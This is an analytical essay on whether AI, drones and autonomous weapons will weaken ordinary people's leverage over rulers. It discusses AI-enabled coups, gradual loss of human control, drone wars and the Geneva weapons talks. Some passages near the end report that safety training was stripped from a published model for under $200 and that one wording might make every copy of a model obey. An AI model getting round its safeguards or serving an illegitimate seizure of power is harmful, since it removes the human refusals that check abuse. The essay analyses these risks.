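One reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* objected that rulers would still need legitimacy, because force alone can't hold a mine among hostile people. In his 2014 essay, also titled *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, Smith accepts that this was true in what he calls the Age of the Gun. Tanks and bombers could always kill men with rifles, but they were so expensive that guerrillas with AK-47s could make a long war too costly even for the United States. He expected cheap robots to end the guerrillas'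 advantage.

Besides the cost, an occupier faces the problem of identifying its enemies. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued that armies depend on civilians for this information. An occupier without informants kills the wrong people, and their relatives join the other side. If it had more robots but no better information, it would only kill the wrong people faster. Better surveillance might help, because the occupier could use it to identify enemies without anyone's cooperation.

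The Chinese region of Xinjiang is probably the closest thing to a test. The government built one of the most intensive surveillance systems in the world to control the Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, and it detained perhaps a million people or more. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold also found advertisements for more than 90,000 police and security jobs in the year from August 2016, and many of the recruits came from the minorities themselves. Controlling a hostile population with AI therefore still took a great many people, and the government was able to recruit them. The main estimates in *AI-tocracy* leave out much of Xinjiang's spending because they exclude contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40 per cent of the region's police AI contracts.

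The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *Democracy and Robots*, a 2018 set of lecture slides, that automation would make occupation attractive again. A state can make what it wants, buy it or take it, and it takes more when taking requires fewer resources. He thought this could bring a second colonial era abroad and repression at home, where governments could use the same machines to hold down their own people.

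But Gartzke also thought that robots could not settle a war by themselves. Even if a government destroys every machine its enemy has, the enemy still has to decide to give up. A side that has no soldiers to kill on the battlefield will look for people it can reach. In the example, the commoners have no chance against 5,000 machines in a field, but they might poison the ruler's well or kill his pilots on their way home. Automated force could therefore remove the threat of open revolt but leave rulers afraid of terrorism and assassination. That fear probably wouldn't win anyone concessions, since a frightened ruler with cheap machines may use more of them.

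How much legitimacy a ruler needs depends on what he wants from people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even tax collection relies mostly on voluntary compliance, because no state can supervise every taxpayer. A ruler who wants a working city needs millions of people to cooperate every day, while one who only wants oil or minerals needs far fewer. Teodoro Obiang, who has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979, needs little from his subjects, many of whom are poor. Most of the country's wealth comes from offshore oil that foreign companies extract, and for years he relied on Moroccan guards.

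### Whether rulers will still need workers

Obiang's method doesn't work for a country whose wealth comes from designing chips or writing software. Gartzke thought that governments could not coerce this kind of work and would have to reward it. That claim is too strong, since Stalin got good aircraft out of imprisoned engineers, but few rulers have run a whole modern economy that way. If machines replaced only soldiers and police, workers could still strike or leave, and those with rare skills could bargain for good terms.

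This is why von Knebel considers automated labour, and the inequality that may follow, a greater danger to democracy than automated armies. Elites who need neither workers nor soldiers would see only disadvantages in letting people vote. Voters would want more redistribution as inequality grew, the rich would resist harder, and inequality would grow further. In Acemoglu's model, inequality makes the rich more willing to use repression for the same reason, and cheap robots would enable them to do so.

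von Knebel adds two ways in which AI could help autocrats that have nothing to do with force. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy from Moscow, which AI might make possible. Wealth could also become harder to move. Factory owners who could take their money abroad had less to fear from voters, which made democracy easier for them to accept, whereas oil wells stay where they are. If data centres turn out to be more like oil wells than factories, their owners may fight harder to keep voters from power. Researchers disagree about whether the comparison holds.

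The larger the economy, the less generous the rich would have to be to support everyone else. If AI made a country a hundred times richer, a tax of 1 per cent would raise as much as the whole country earns now. *Drones will cause an upheaval of society* predicts a darker outcome, in which the owners of robot armies refuse to pay even that and everyone else lives outside the gates of their estates. The same technology could lead to either outcome, so the forecast depends mostly on a guess about the owners' character.

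Rentier states, which live on oil revenue, are the usual evidence for what happens when governments don't need their people's work. Kulveit and colleagues cite them to show that a government with its own income listens less to its citizens. But many of these governments are far more generous than Obiang's. Qatar gives its citizens free schooling, health care and well-paid public jobs, though almost no say in government. About nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and get much less. Economic need doesn't explain this difference, because Qatar needs its foreign building workers' labour more than its citizens'. The workers are treated worse because each of them is easy to replace, and because the ruling family regards the citizens as its own people and relies on their loyalty.

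Von Knebel suggests that rich autocracies that look after their citizens might be the most stable kind, because they would have the popular support that democracies usually enjoy. Some of their citizens' gains would count as moral progress under the definition used here if they lasted, but nothing would guarantee that the next ruler kept them.

### Who would command the machines

These writers agree that ordinary people would lose leverage, but they disagree about who would gain it. Smith expected it to go to very rich people with private armies. He told libertarians that the state had been the main threat to freedom in the Age of the Gun, but that the main threat in the next age would be men who could take anybody's property. This argument leaves out government armies. A billionaire with 10,000 drones would first have to defeat a state with a million, or persuade it to tolerate him.

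*AI-Enabled Coups* describes a more plausible route, in which someone takes over machines that a government already owns. This could be a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company with access to abilities nobody else has. The change would be sudden and require only a small group. Past coups have often succeeded with a few battalions because other units waited to see who would win. Machines would presumably obey whoever controlled their software without waiting.

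Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose power without a coup or anyone setting out to take it. Each government would automate its army, offices and courts to keep up with rivals and save money. Elections would continue, but officials would rely on AI to draft the laws and explain them. Protests would matter less to a state that needed little cooperation from its people, and eventually there might be no human in control.

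Their argument relies on the claim that institutions have served people's interests reliably only because they needed people to take part. This extends the moderate version of the coercion claim from weapons to work, taxes and culture. The wider version is easier to defend, since strikes and taxes have won things that rifles did not. But like the narrower version, it has trouble explaining why infants and animals are protected. If voters with leverage won that protection, they did so because they cared about the powerless. Whether future holders of power would care is a separate question from how much leverage everyone else has.

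### Rights that outlast their causes

Rights may survive even if the reasons for granting them disappear, as the vote survived the end of conscription. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969, and its government could have become less dependent on its citizens, as the governments of many oil states did. But Norway remained one of the most democratic countries, probably because it already had strong parties, honest courts and a long habit of voting. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* cites research that calls such institutions a "protective belt" around democracy.

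Norway is still a mild test, because its government went on taxing its people heavily and needed their work and cooperation. No rulers have ever been able to do without almost all of their people, so there is no example of a country keeping its rights under those conditions. The post's author also asks what gives courts and parties their power. A court has no soldiers of its own, so its rulings depend on officials who carry them out.

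On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent special forces to the National Assembly. Citizens blocked the entrances, and many soldiers moved slowly or avoided confrontation. The special forces' commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag out the lawmakers, and that he did not carry out the order. Within hours, 190 members gathered and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of the soldiers and police with making the vote possible.

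South Korea's constitution, its free press, and its public's memory of military rule explain why the crowd came and why the soldiers hesitated. But the lawmakers also needed a few hours in which nobody forced them out of the building. Machines under the president's direct control would have followed his orders without delay unless someone had designed them not to, and the vote might never have taken place.

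## Whether AI spreads or concentrates the means of force, and what could be done

If cheap rifles once gave ordinary people some power over their rulers, cheap drones and free AI models might do the same. A drone that can destroy a tank costs a few hundred dollars, and anyone with a good computer can download a capable AI model for free. The argument that AI will take leverage away from most people, by contrast, depends on governments or a few companies owning nearly all the machines.

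### Cheap drones

Ukraine is the best evidence for this. Its general staff says drones killed or severely wounded 32,739 Russian soldiers in September 2026, about 70 per cent of Russia's losses that month (Kyiv Independent, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026). These are one side's figures, but Russia has also largely stopped using tanks in assaults, because much cheaper drones destroy them. Ludwig (2026) thinks drones have become an equalizer for smaller nations, and also cites Iran, which has used cheap drones to attack American bases and use up expensive interceptor missiles.

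Small teams can make drones, but buying enough of them to fight a war takes a state's budget. More than 160 Ukrainian companies, some of them small teams, make first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). Ukraine signed drone contracts worth $7.5 billion in six months, according to Hodunova's *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (2026). Russian manufacturers can build more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, according to Világgazdaság's *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (2026). Drones also need crews. Ukraine's commander-in-chief says Russia wants 165,500 people in its drone forces by the end of 2026 (Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń* (2026)). Drones have therefore made Ukraine more equal to Russia, as imported rifles made Ethiopia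 more equal to a larger power at Adwa, but citizens of Ukraine and Russia haven't gained much power relative to their own governments.

Groups fighting governments have drones too. ACLED (2025), which records political violence worldwide, counted 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in attacks in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Bata and Figueiredo, 2026) describes how rebels in Myanmar build their own drones from commercial parts and freely shared designs.

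Mali's rebels have gone furthest in using armed drones. JNIM, a jihadist group linked to al-Qaeda, carried out fewer than ten armed drone strikes in 2024 and about 80 in 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026). Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), who studied 245 strikes in the region, found that armed groups there now have fibre-optic drones that jamming cannot stop, and have flown a swarm of 25. In April 2026 JNIM and Tuareg separatists jointly attacked Mali's army and its Russian allies, and the separatists took the northern city of Kidal. Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*, describe videos from that assault that closely resemble those from Ukraine.

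*Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen 2026) concludes that cheap drones have given armed groups an advantage over African governments. The advantage may be temporary, since governments can buy cheap drones too. According to the Lowy Institute, Myanmar's junta adopted drones and regained ground in two regions in 2025. Mali and its neighbours have bought armed drones from Turkey.

It is also unclear what ordinary people gain when armed groups get drones. Colombian groups have used theirs mainly against the security forces, but in Mexico the Jalisco New Generation Cartel and its rivals have mostly attacked communities in territory they are fighting over, according to Infobae's *Drones del narco atacaron en 17 estados de México* (2026). Villagers there have two armed powers to fear instead of one. They could buy drones too, but West African farmers could also buy muskets, and the outcome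 there depended on who could organize the men carrying them.

### Disrupting and governing

A group can do a government great damage without being able to replace it. In autumn 2025 JNIM attacked so many fuel tankers on the roads to Bamako, Mali's capital, that the government closed the country's schools for two weeks. To run Bamako, JNIM would have had to collect taxes, settle disputes and find out who was breaking the rules, and drones armed with grenades are poorly suited to those tasks. Even in battle, drones do only part of the fighting. When JNIM ambushed a convoy near Niono in September 2026, drones struck first and fighters on the ground followed. Latvia's security service thinks drones have made the war in Ukraine more dynamic from day to day but less likely to end in a breakthrough by either side, according to hirado.hu's *Ukrajnai háború* (2026).

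Disruption can help win a reform, as it did in the Swing riots, but a great many labourers set the fires in those riots. Three men with a drone can burn a fuel depot even if nobody agrees with them, so their attack gives a ruler much less reason to think a concession would bring peace.

### Chips and downloadable models

The most capable AI is far more concentrated than drones are. In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined total of roughly $650 billion that year, mostly on data centres and chips. That is more than forty times what Ukraine was spending on drones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China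 about 15 per cent.

The models themselves spread more easily. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and alter them, and the developer cannot take them back. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card were about a year behind the best models overall.

A year's delay hardly matters for tasks like steering a drone into a propane tank, where an old model is good enough because the target doesn't adapt. It matters much more when one side's software has to outperform the other's.

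Two sides with the same AI model are still unequal if one has far more hardware to run it on. Suppose a protest movement and a security ministry both use the same free model, which can read 1,000 messages an hour on one graphics card. The movement has 100 cards and the ministry has 100,000. In a day the movement can read 2.4 million messages, which may be enough for planning a march. The ministry, which wants to monitor the population, can read 2.4 billion, or ten from each of 240 million people.

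On present evidence, AI and drones seem to spread the power to disrupt much more than the power to govern. This is bad for governments, and it only sometimes helps the people they govern.

### Offence and defence

Rudolf Laine, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, thinks technologists should deliberately tip the balance by building "technologies of liberalism", which help people keep others out of their bodies, property and private affairs. He draws on Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, whose "d/acc" programme calls for speeding up some technologies ahead of others. Buterin leaves open whether the "d" means defence, decentralization or democracy.

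Laine's best example is encryption. Scrambling a message takes almost no effort, while unscrambling it without the key could take a supercomputer hundreds of years. This gives the defender a bigger advantage than walls or armour ever did. He quotes the economist David Friedman, who argued in the 1990s that unregulated encryption had become the modern equivalent of the right to bear arms, because governments and citizens would fight over information more than with weapons. Laine's other examples include vaccines that people could make quickly at home, ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs, solar panels and 3D printers.

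A commenter under the essay objects that defence doesn't protect the weak from someone much stronger. A government that can't break the encryption can beat the owner with a wrench until he gives up the key, an argument nicknamed the five-dollar wrench. Hiding that you have a secret is hardly easier, since software can spot unusual behaviour. The commenter argues that only offensive weapons help, because they give the powerful a reason to win over "little guys instead of oppressing them". Another reader replies that this principle leads to guerrilla war, as in Afghanistan.

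Threatening someone with a wrench to get their password works against one person with one secret, but it works less well against a whole country. A government that can read unencrypted messages needs only software to watch ten million people. If they all encrypt their messages, and an interrogator can break one person a day, 1,000 interrogators would need more than 27 years to interrogate them all. Encryption therefore makes the government depend again on a large number of willing interrogators, any of whom might refuse. It doesn't protect the first person arrested, though, and the government could still frighten most people by torturing a few.

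The commenter's other objection is that defences can shield abusers as well as their victims. The commenter's example is people who torture simulated minds behind unbreakable encryption, but the problem is older, since a castle protected a baron from both his king and his peasants. It is serious for encryption and armour, which protect whatever is behind them, but much less so for vaccines, because immunity to a disease doesn't help anyone oppress others.

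Laine admits that people also avoid coercion by depending on one another through trade, and that this is in tension with self-sufficiency. The commenter has a larger difficulty, because if only widely held offensive power protects people, and AI weapons favour whoever is already strong, there is nothing left to recommend. The comment ends by predicting tyranny "no matter what".

### If anyone could kill millions

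The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) is the usual argument against spreading threats as a way to make rulers behave. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered a way to make a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept such a bomb from the public, and among billions of people a few would have used it. He thinks someone may eventually invent something like this, perhaps in biology, and that civilization would probably not survive it without much stronger policing and global government.

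A rifle, unlike such a weapon, threatens a government only when many people take up arms together. Suppose a country has ten million people and it takes 100,000 armed rebels to endanger the government. Only a widely shared grievance can produce that many rebels, so a ruler can respond by giving them what they want. Now suppose one person can kill a million, and one person in a million is willing to. The ruler faces ten such people. They may want ten different things, and one may simply want everybody dead, so no reform would satisfy them all. His only protection is to watch everyone closely enough to stop them first.

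Bostrom describes what that might involve, including a "freedom tag" that everyone would have to wear, with cameras and microphones that transmit to monitoring stations. He does not simply recommend it, but if he is right about what such weapons would require, spreading them would end in the greatest concentration of power in history. Laine fears that engineered pandemics could also lead to a concentration of power, so he wants better defences before a government uses the danger as an excuse.

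*Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble* (Wroe, 2026) begins with the American slogan that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. Whether or not the slogan is right about guns, it fails for a plague, because a good person who has a virus can't use it to stop someone else's.

Most drones are still like rifles, in that each needs a pilot and kills only a few people. Autonomy could change that. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) gives the example of a swarm that its owner programs to kill everyone carrying a poster or speaking a certain language. One person could then do what once took a militia, because weapons without human crews would let a murderer act without accomplices, just as they would let a ruler act without soldiers.

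The inference also fails because the fact that something caused an improvement does not justify doing it again. Cholera outbreaks frightened nineteenth-century cities into building sewers, but that would not justify spreading cholera to get more sewers built. Under Gauthier's proviso, a threat may be justified if it ends existing coercion, but a weapon that can depopulate a city mostly threatens people who have coerced no one.

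### Keeping a person in the decision

A ban on machines that choose their own targets would be meant to preserve soldiers' power to refuse. The strength of that power would depend on how many people a ruler needed to cooperate. In the earlier example, 21 men with 50 machines each could beat the whole population. If the law allowed each person to supervise only five machines, the ruler would need more than 200 willing people, but he had only 100.

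An expert group in Geneva has been preparing a treaty. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a responsible chain of command, a way to switch the weapon off, and limits on how long, how far and how often it can attack unaided. The draft sets no ratio of people to weapons, so a government could meet all these requirements with one loyal officer and a very large number of drones.

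The more common objection is that the person's approval can become meaningless. Kenneth Roth, the former head of Human Rights Watch, makes it in a column that Formosa Deportiva reposted. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target that the Lavender system suggested also said that he added nothing except a stamp of approval. The army conceded, Roth writes, that about 10 per cent of the people it had marked for killing did not belong to Hamas's military wing. Another soldier said he trusted the machine more than a comrade who had just lost a friend. His view is understandable, since grieving soldiers do commit atrocities, but such trust means that an army can keep people in the decision and still get hardly any refusals from them.

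### The Geneva talks

The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and has banned weapons such as blinding lasers. Countries decide by consensus, so any country can block a rule. In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a list of elements for a possible agreement. In November the countries gave themselves two more years to "elaborate" an agreement, without promising that it would be binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The United States had proposed five years of discussion about voluntary guidelines.

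The most important limit of the talks, for the coercion claim, is that they are about war. Roth, who thinks robots might have saved Hosni Mubarak in 2011, complains that lawyers sent by Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin kept repression out of the September report. The text does seem to have narrowed. The December draft required human control so that weapons would comply with international law in general, "in particular" the laws of war. When the group's chairman presented the final version, he referred to international law "applicable in armed conflict", according to a transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

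But the limit comes from the convention itself, not from the two governments. When countries extended the convention to civil wars in 2001, they expressly excluded riots and similar disturbances. It therefore doesn't cover a protest like the one in Tahrir Square, and a stronger text under the same convention would have had the same gap.

A ban on weapons that target people would help indirectly, because an army that never built them could not lend them to the police. The International Committee of the Red Cross asks for such a ban in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), partly because it expects police forces and armed groups to use these weapons once they exist. The September elements do not include the ban. Human Rights Watch argues in *‘Killer Robots’ Threaten Human Rights During War, Peace* (2025) that machines cannot judge a tense crowd well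 enough to respect the right of assembly.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the consensus talks, as campaigners did to get a ban on landmines in 1997. In October 2026, 163 countries backed a call in a committee of the UN General Assembly to negotiate an agreement, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A new treaty could also cover the police if the countries negotiating it wanted it to.

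The main objection to a treaty is that the countries with the best machines would not sign it. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no need for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to control its own weapons. Treaties can also fail just when they become hard to keep. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, had left the landmine treaty by early 2026. A government that fears invasion will probably keep a weapon even if it might one day misuse that weapon at home.

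### Machines that refuse

If machines replace soldiers, manufacturers could build them to refuse some of the orders that soldiers might have refused. Anthropic applies this idea to its Claude models in the constitution it published for them in January 2026. It notes that people seizing power illegitimately have historically needed many others to cooperate, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

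"Law-Following AI" (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars, proposes that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when their owners tell them to. They think this matters most in government, where an agent loyal only to its boss would help him break the law. Soldiers already have a similar duty to disobey clearly illegal orders.

South Korea's failed coup supports this proposal. The country's constitution lets a president who declares martial law restrict the courts and the executive, but not the National Assembly. A machine that followed the law would have refused to drag out the lawmakers, without needing courage to do so.

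The law is a poor guide where the rulers write it, though. In 1904 a machine that followed Louisiana's law would have kept nearly all the state's Black men from voting. Anthropic's test of legitimacy is meant to be broader. It includes whether someone gained power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. Louisiana's government would have failed that test, but the test also gives a company's document a good deal of influence over which governments count as legitimate.

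Machines would also refuse differently from people. The ruler's 100 soldiers each had a different threshold for refusing, but a hundred copies of one model would all have much the same threshold. If they all refuse, the ruler has no army, but wording that gets one copy to obey may work on all of them.

The most serious objection is that whoever controls the training can remove the refusal. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to resist retraining, because nobody can yet be sure that a model's values are good, and a model with bad values would be dangerous if it resisted correction. So Claude's refusal lasts only as long as the company wants it to. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-purpose models. In 2025 the company announced versions for national security agencies that refuse less often when they handle classified material. Governments can also download a model and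 change it without asking a company. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's published models for less than $200.

This makes downloadable models awkward for anyone who wants AI to be widely available and also able to refuse orders. Publishing a model's weights gives ordinary people the same software as their government, but it also gives the government a copy that will follow its orders.

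### Suppliers that refuse

A company can refuse military work even when its machines would carry it out. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to the company's work on Project Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. Google's withdrawal made little difference to the military, because Palantir took over much of the work.

Anthropic then had its own dispute with the US defence department. It had agreed in 2025 to supply the military, but would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without a human decision. The department insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily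 blocked the measures.

Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* cites the quarrel as a sign of how little the military now values human judgement. It is at least as good a sign of how little one supplier can achieve by refusing. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide its own models, although it said that it had kept similar limits. Anthropic's refusal was also narrower than it may sound. According to Palladium, the American military used Maven, which included Anthropic's AI, in the war against Iran. On autonomous weapons, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued mainly that today's models were not reliable enough, an objection that could cease to apply as they improve.

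A supplier's refusal to sell matters only if the customer can't buy elsewhere. If ASML stopped selling its machines, no other company could replace them for years. That would give a handful of executives a veto over governments, even elected ones, and voters couldn't remove those executives. Having more suppliers would prevent this, but would also weaken any one company's refusal. Employees may be a better safeguard, because thousands of people are harder to replace all at once, at least until AI can do their jobs.

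### An AI for everyone

Wide ownership of AI would give people mostly economic power, because they would have something that others need. Laine hopes that many people will cheaply train their own models on what they know about their work and run them privately on rented computers, with encryption to keep the computers' owner from looking. He argues that much useful knowledge is local and unwritten, so the people who have it could still bargain. He works on this at a company called Workshop Labs, so he has a stake in being right.

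He concedes that AI needs expensive central infrastructure, and that his argument fails if the big laboratories collect that local knowledge quickly enough. A private model would also give its owner only limited help against force. It might help him find a lawyer or plan a strike, or warn him about a police raid, but it would not stop the raid. Another commenter doubts that most people would bother with a private model, since they tend to give up control for convenience.

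Governments could instead give every citizen a share in the companies or data centres that own the machines. This would answer von Knebel's worry about inequality better than a personal chatbot would, because the income would not depend on anybody's skills. But shareholders rely on courts to enforce their rights and on officials to obey the courts. A ruler whose own machines guarded the data centres could quickly cancel the shares, much as Louisiana cancelled votes, unless someone he still needed refused to help him.
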